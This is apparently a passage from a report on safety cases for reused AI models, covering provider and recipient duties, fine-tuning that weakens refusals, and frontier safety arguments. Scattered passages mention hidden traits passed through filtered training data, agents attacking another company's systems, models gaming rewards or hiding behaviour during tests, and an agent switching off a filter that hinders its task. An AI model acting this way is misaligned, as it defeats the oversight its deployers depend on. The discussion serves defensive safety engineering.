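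- for each of the provider's claims, whether it tested the claim again, kept it for a stated reason, or withdrew it;
- the results of its own tests and the conditions in which it ran them.

An invented example shows what can happen without the third item.

| Organisation | What it does | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Releases a model's weights | "The model refuses 98% of dangerous medical questions. This applies only to the unmodified weights." |
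| Health-software firm | Trains the model on Portuguese medical questions and tests only its accuracy | "Based on a model that refuses 98% of dangerous medical questions." |
| Patients' charity | Puts the firm's model in a public chatbot | "Our chatbot refuses 98% of dangerous medical questions." |

The firm's sentence is true, but it omits the condition that the weights are unmodified, and the charity reads it as a claim about the new model. If the training has reduced refusals to 80%, the chatbot answers ten times as many dangerous questions as the charity expects. The charity could ask the provider, but the provider has never seen the firm's version. The firm was in the best position to catch the error, but copying the provider's figure took less effort than running the test.

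Chae and colleagues would let people who modify a model refer to the original card but not copy it word for word. They also suggest signing cards digitally, which would show that nobody had altered the card but not that it describes these weights. If the card also contained a digital fingerprint of the weights file, the charity's software could detect that the card and the file didn't match.

Problems can also pass between organisations that share no weights. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model produced sequences of numbers, and researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned. A firm that buys training examples written by a model therefore can't establish that they are safe just by reading them.

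### Whether providers should allow modification

A provider that forbids modification can keep vouching for its own results. If the model runs behind an API, the provider can enforce the ban by not offering fine-tuning. A ban on modifying downloadable weights is much harder to enforce, since the provider can't see what people do on their own machines. Most providers of open weights don't attempt one. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models had permissive open-source licences, which let anyone modify the models. A ban would also have prevented the Armenian project, and it could push recipients towards other models with weaker safeguards.

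As a compromise, the provider of a hosted model can limit how it is modified by inspecting the training data, restricting the learning rate and testing the result before anyone uses it. Inspecting the data isn't enough, because training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, and filtered examples can still carry hidden traits. The provider's tests may also miss the inputs that trigger the problem in the recipient's setting.

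Others want providers to help. Schreiber and Goldstein ask API providers to offer checkpoints and tools for monitoring alignment during training. Hacker and Holweg propose joint testing, with simpler compliance for small firms, which would remain liable for harm. The main objections are the cost to providers and the risk of misuse, since a tool that shows when safety training is weakening would also help someone remove it deliberately.

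For hosted models, support combined with limits seems best, because the provider can rerun its safety tests on every modified version and give the recipient the results. Providers of open weights can't do that, but they could fine-tune their own model on a few harmless data sets before release and publish how much its refusals weaken. That result would go in the field describing what happens when the condition "the weights are unmodified" is false. It would also let a hospital that expects to fine-tune choose a model that keeps its safety training.

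## Safety cases in other fields and for general models

Once the Portuguese hospital has compared assumptions, tested the model and added safeguards, it has evidence from several organisations about different parts of its system. Engineers in many industries combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters in the 1980s.

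A safety case has to argue that the system achieves an outcome. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a checklist of good practices, which a developer could complete without showing that the system is safe. But the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft warned that a safety case can also become a paper exercise. There is little firm evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, and industries have adopted them mainly because the idea seems sensible.

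### How an assumption enters the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a common way to draw a safety case as a diagram. Claims, which GSN calls goals, branch into narrower claims until each one is supported by evidence, such as a test report. Boxes beside the claims hold the context (facts about the system and its setting), the justification for a choice, and the assumptions, which the argument relies on but doesn't prove. An assumption applies to the claim beside it and to everything below that claim.

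McDermid and colleagues reproduce a template in which the main claim is that a machine-learning model satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. The template assumes that the wider safety process has identified those requirements. If that process missed an important one, the system can be dangerous even if the evidence for the claim is flawless.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check the system against its safety requirements. According to the paper, investigators have instead traced failures to requirements that didn't deal with all the hazards, sometimes because of mistakes in earlier steps, such as describing the aircraft's surroundings.

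A small argument with invented figures, for the hospital's message sorter, shows what happens when an assumption turns out to be false. The provider's result, claim G3, assumes that adults write about their own symptoms.

| Claim | Support | If the assumption is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| G1: The message sorter is acceptably safe for the hospital's patients | G2, G5 and G6 | Loses its support |
| G2: At most one urgent message in 1,000 keeps a level that is too low | G3 and G4 together | Loses its support |
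| G3: The model gives too low a level to at most one urgent message in 100 | The provider's tests | Loses its support |
| G4: Nurses correct nine in ten of the levels that are too low | A trial with planted errors | Needs another look |
| G5: A message without a level goes to the top of the queue | A software test | Stands |
| G6: The model can't send messages or change records | Blocked attempts to do both | Stands |

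The claims that lose their support may still be true, but the hospital can no longer rely on them. The hospital gets about eight urgent messages a day, so G2 originally allowed about three of them a year to keep a level that was too low. If one urgent message in five is about somebody else, the provider's tests don't rule out the model getting all of those wrong. Even if nurses still correct nine in ten errors, the argument now allows about 60 uncorrected errors a year.

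The diagram places the assumption beside G3, so it doesn't formally apply to the nurses in G4, but G4 may still depend on it. If the hospital planted errors only in messages from adults about themselves, it doesn't know how well nurses catch errors in messages about children. Safety case writers should look for assumptions shared by the evidence for different claims, even if the diagram doesn't connect those claims.

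Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between measured claims, which report a test result, and useful claims, which someone wants to rely on. A measured claim might be that the model gave too low a level to 10 of 2,000 urgent messages in the provider's test, and the useful claim that it will do so for at most one in 100 at the hospital. Assumptions of use belong in the step from the first claim to the second. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend attaching doubts, which they call defeaters, to any part of the argument. Before the case is finished, its authors must answer each doubt or accept it as a remaining risk. The hospital could record every assumption it has marked "unknown" as a defeater, so that nobody forgets it before launch.

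GSN also lets people divide a safety case into modules, so one organisation's argument can refer to a claim that another organisation supports. The hospital could leave the evidence for G3 in the provider's module. Each assumption in that module would then become a claim in the hospital's module and would need evidence there.

### What the provider and the recipient owe in three fields

Industrial, aviation and medical rules allow engineers to reuse components but divide the work differently. The table compares the general standard for industrial safety systems (IEC 61508), the US Federal Aviation Administration's circular on reusable software (AC 20-148) and the standard for medical device software (IEC 62304).

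| Rules | What the provider owes | What the recipient owes | Who sets the component's requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, safety manual | A description of the component's functions and version, failure data for hardware, and constraints on its use | Meet the constraints or justify a departure, and show that the component suits the safety function | The provider, for an assumed use |
| AC 20-148, reusable software | Evidence for the software objectives it claims to have met, a data sheet with limits and assumptions, and a list of open problems | Meet the remaining objectives, test the software in its actual setting, and assess the open problems for this aircraft | The provider, for an assumed use |
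| IEC 62304, software of unknown provenance | Nothing | Specify what the component must do and what it needs in order to run, check published lists of faults, and assess new versions | The recipient |

Under the first two sets of rules, the recipient receives a description written for it and checks whether the description fits, but a medical device maker starts without one.

The aviation rules also involve the regulator. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the FAA certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software as part of a specific aircraft. The circular lets a provider reuse FAA-accepted evidence in later projects, but that evidence doesn't establish that the software is safe for every aircraft. The US Food and Drug Administration has suggested a confidential file on general-purpose models that would work similarly.

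A recipient of a general-purpose model is in much the same position as the medical device maker. Under the EU's AI Act, it gets some documents but not a tested set of requirements, so it should write its own requirements before reading the provider's results. The hospital might require that the model assign a level to every message, answer within ten seconds, and set the level too low for at most one urgent message in 100. It is then less likely to accept a good score on something it doesn't need.

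### Pilot responses on the Boeing 737 MAX

A provider can document an assumption, have experts review it, and still be wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within a few seconds, using familiar controls and procedures.

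In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor activated MCAS on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In a 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the nose go down, but it hadn't simulated the sensor fault that would cause this. On the real flights, the fault also set off several warnings, including a shaking control column and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The Board concluded that Boeing's assumptions hadn't adequately accounted for how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses.

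The pilots in the simulator had one problem to solve, but those in the accidents had to work out which of several alarms mattered. A hospital could make the same mistake if it tests its nurses by planting a model error on a quiet morning. When the model fails because the clinic's software has sent it garbled text, the nurses may also be dealing with missing records and a growing queue, and the test wouldn't show how many errors they catch under those conditions. To test a human safeguard, the recipient should simulate the cause of the error and all its other effects.

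Bloomfield and Rushby also criticize how the safety requirements handled a single failed sensor. As with Ariane 5, the equipment could meet its specification and still destroy the aircraft. A better assumption about pilots would have helped, as would a design that depended less on them.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Safety engineers judge a system in its setting, so it is unclear what a safety case for a model alone could establish. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people use it. Its main example is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with the harmful content on the linked page. The model has no access to that page, so it could reliably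 refuse phishing requests only by refusing to write any emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example in email scanners. They add that people have a reason to prefer treating safety as a property of the model, because it would make responsibility simple. A company would be liable only if its safety guarantee failed.

Their argument is convincing for misuse that a model can't distinguish from harmless use, but they don't claim it covers everything. They accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They originally listed intimate images made without consent too, but withdrew that example because a model can't detect whether the person consented. They also exclude harm from relying on wrong medical or legal advice, where they think studying models makes sense. The hospital's main hazard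 is of this kind. Its safety also depends on the nurses and the software, but the provider can still measure the model's error rate and pass it on.

O'Keefe (2024) agrees with parts of this in a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, but objects to blanket statements because some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and choosing between them takes judgement. The two essays seem closer than their titles suggest, since both allow exceptions. A safety contract fits both views because it lets a provider make a claim about the model while stating what must be true outside it.

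*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* distinguishes capabilities that are a concern wherever people use the model, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight. It argues that developers should show with high confidence that models don't behave in these ways, but shouldn't call a model "safe" on that basis. Someone still has to assess the risk once the setting is known.

### Joining the provider's argument to the recipient's

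McDermid and colleagues think developers' and deployers' safety work can be mutually supportive, for example through the deviation classes they suggest for hazard studies. The BIG argument connects the two through linked modules. Its ethical argument, about who benefits and who bears the risk, depends on an argument for each system, which in turn depends on an argument for each model, whether general-purpose or built for a single job.

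The system module suits assumptions of use especially well because it contains one claim that the system is safe inside its defined setting and another that it remains safe outside it. A recipient using this structure therefore has to say what happens when an assumption fails. For the hospital, the second claim might rest on software that sends a nurse any type of message the model wasn't tested on.

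An example in the paper shows how a medical hazard can become a measurable requirement for a model. Researchers had trained a model to recommend treatment for sepsis, including doses of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. A sudden change of dose can seriously harm a patient. In 2,160 cases, the model recommended such a change 35% of the time, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers then retrained the model with information about changes in dose and a penalty for large ones. The share fell to 8%, which is still nearly three times the clinicians' share. This reduction doesn't establish that patients would do better.

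A recipient of a closed general-purpose model could identify the hazard and count the sudden changes, but it couldn't change how the provider trained the model. It would have to block large changes with other software or choose a different model. The BIG argument joins the two modules in theory, but acknowledges an urgent need for case studies on actual AI systems. The method is more convincing as a way to find gaps than as proof that two organisations can fill them together.

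### Safety cases for the most capable models

Another group of researchers has adapted safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They are mainly concerned with catastrophes, such as a biological attack that a model helped to prepare. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible arguments into four kinds. The last column of the table shows how reuse could affect each.

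| Argument | Main claim | What a recipient could change |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause a catastrophe | New tools or further training may add abilities |
| Control | Safeguards prevent a catastrophe | Downloaded weights come without the provider's filters and monitoring |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but behaves as intended | Further training may weaken this behaviour |
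| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges that the model is safe | The adviser may have judged another version or setting |

Inability is the easiest of these arguments to apply to models with downloadable weights, because it doesn't rely on the model refusing requests. If a model can't design a weapon, removing its refusals won't enable it to. But this argument will apply to fewer models as they become more capable. McDermid and colleagues doubt the deference argument in particular, because an adviser trained on the same data as the model may share its flaws.

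Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and put assumptions under scope. Their illustrative case allows for a year of improvements in prompts and supporting software, and for additional training that uses about 10% of the original computing power. Once changes exceed these margins, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

Providers could usefully give recipients an expiry condition like this, because recipients might not realise that a finding such as "the model can't automate a cyberattack" can become outdated even if the weights stay the same. For example, somebody may publish better supporting software that lets the same weights do more. The margin also differs from the EU's legal test. A firm that used 25% of the original computing power to modify a model would probably exceed the margin in Buhl's example, but it would be below the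 one-third threshold in the European Commission's guidelines.

### Objections to frontier safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that work on frontier safety cases borrows the name of an engineering method but follows too little of it. Engineers in other fields normally start a safety case early in development and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Frontier safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because the aircraft survived a test.

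They also find gaps in the arguments. One published example gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why the evidence is enough. The missing explanation would probably contain several assumptions, for instance that the testers had as much skill and time as a real attacker.

Their objection to a separate safety case for pretraining, the model's initial training, is less convincing. They argue that dividing the argument hides how the stages affect each other. But the argument for a reused model has to be divided, because no single organisation sees all the stages. The BIG argument also uses modules, and Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both papers. The division seems acceptable as long as people document what each part requires from the others.

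Clymer and colleagues also suggested that a separate team write a "risk case", which argues that the model is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities including the British defence ministry have considered and rejected risk cases. Yet McDermid and colleagues, again including Habli, thought that setting the two cases against each other might have considerable merit. An opposing argument could help a recipient, who would otherwise read only the provider's reasons for confidence.

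In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt extends the concern about one-sided arguments. He would prefer AI companies to focus on publishing risk reports, which gather the evidence about how much danger their work currently poses. He expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad safety cases and make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. He would still let a company include a safety case in its risk report, where others could criticise it.

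Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt's criticism applies to the confirmatory paperwork that safety engineers have long warned against. This doesn't fully answer Greenblatt, who is worried about what happens to people's judgement when their job is to argue that a product is safe. The Nimrod review shows that experience with safety cases doesn't remove this danger. What the document is called matters less to a recipient than whether it includes unfavourable results. A list of conditions under which the model does badly would help the hospital more than a well-constructed argument that leaves them out.

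### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Safety cases have recently begun to cover training as well as release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

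The proposal followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposal would have developers check training data for tasks that reward cheating and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Developers would also store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and use a monitoring system that automatically pauses a run before it leads to harm. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases as one of its new processes.

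This partly provides the continuous process that Feakins and colleagues want. However, the September guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not deployment, and a safety case for training may assume conditions that end when the model is released. For example, OpenAI now believes that frontier training should take place without live internet access, but a recipient may connect the finished model to the internet. Evidence that training was well contained would then give no reason to think that the recipient's product is well contained.

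### Where the comparison with older fields breaks down

Engineers in older fields can usually check a component against a fixed specification. A general-purpose model has no specification that covers everything people might ask it to do. Bloomfield and Rushby think application builders have to define the setting, the hazards and the requirements. They suggest model developers study a range of representative applications in detail and ask which general claims would be most useful to those builders.

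The missing specification is a smaller problem for a recipient with a narrow use. The hospital can specify that the model must return a number from 1 to 6, and can have nurses decide the right number for each message in a set. A company that offers a chatbot for any purpose can specify some things the chatbot must never do, but not what a good answer would be in every case. The older methods therefore apply better to the hospital's message sorter than to the chatbot, even if both use the same model.

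Being able to inspect the design is harder to replace. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety work requires this, with developers doing much of the analysis and independent reviewers checking their work. Even with full access to the weights, developers can't yet trace most of a language model's behaviour to its causes the way a chip supplier can trace a chip's. They have to rely on tests and attempts to make the model misbehave, which Bloomfield and Rushby think give very little confidence.

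A model's written reasoning gives some insight into how the model reached its answer, but it may not be accurate. OpenAI checks its models' reasoning for signs of cheating, but a recipient may see only the final answer. A provider that relies on such monitoring should state this as an assumption, because its safety claim may not apply where nobody can monitor the reasoning.

Limited visibility also restricts how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate. A common aviation target is a probability of catastrophic failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the 3/n rule, establishing that rate from failure-free testing alone would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Aircraft makers instead combine tests with a detailed understanding of the design, and they design aircraft so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. Developers lack such a detailed understanding of language models, so longer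 testing alone won't bring the models up to aviation's standard.

The targets proposed for frontier AI raise the same difficulty. In the illustrative case by Buhl and colleagues, a one in 10 million chance per year that a model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is unacceptable. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt suggests that a company might have to keep the total existential risk from its work below 0.25% over its lifetime. Spread over 25 years, that is one in 10,000 per year, about 1,000 times the probability in Buhl's example, for a far worse outcome. Neither figure is a settled standard, and the first applies to one model while the second covers a whole company. But such a large difference suggests that the field hasn't agreed on what "safe enough" means, let alone how to show it.

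A recipient can sometimes reach a demanding target by adding a simpler component that it understands well. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose once in 100 cases, and separate software with a maximum dose for each patient fails to block one dangerous dose in 10,000. If the failures are independent, one dangerous dose in a million gets through:

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such guards when checking an answer is easier than producing it, though they warn against assuming that two components fail independently. Here, a wrong weight in the patient's record could cause errors in both the model's output and the dose limit. Such guards also don't help much with the hospital's messages, because software that could reliably detect when an urgency level was too low could assign the level itself.

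Models also change much faster than the components that older rules were designed for. According to McDermid and colleagues, traditional safety work has focused on the decision to put a system into service and has scrutinised later updates less. That is reasonable when updates are small and rare, but it would be a mistake for a model behind an API, where a single update can replace the whole component.

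Modules can limit the work, though. If the provider updates the model in the hospital's small argument, the claims about the software queue and the model's permissions still hold. The hospital would reopen G3, retest the nurses in case the new model makes different mistakes, and check G2 and G1 again. This is much less work than writing a new safety case, as long as somebody has recorded which evidence came from which version. Without that record, a recipient would have to repeat everything or guess, so the older method seems more useful here than its critics might expect.

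The most serious difference is that an agent can change the surroundings its safety depends on. In a safety contract, engineers usually treat the assumption as a fact about the outside world. A microcontroller, for example, doesn't try to disconnect its watchdog. But an agent that can edit settings might turn off a filter because it slows down the task. The agent itself would then have broken the assumption that the filter is on.

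This also undermines the lower bound in probabilistic contracts, which depends on how often the assumption holds. If a recipient measured that frequency with a chatbot and then installed an agent, the assumption could then hold less often. A more capable agent might score better in every test and still make the product less safe, because it finds more ways to leave the tested conditions.

Older fields have some experience with opponents who look for weaknesses, but they have generally treated this as a matter of security, separate from safety. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from its surroundings. The recipient of an AI agent also has to protect its safeguards from the agent they are meant to limit.

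OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their restrictions or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. A recipient can do something similar on a smaller scale by checking whether the model could make each assumption false. If it could, the recipient can remove the model's means of doing so or have another system check the condition. The hospital's message sorter can only read messages and return a number, so it can't switch off its own filters or change the nurses' rota. An agent that manages the hospital's software might be able to do both, and the hospital would then need to allow for the agent making those assumptions false.
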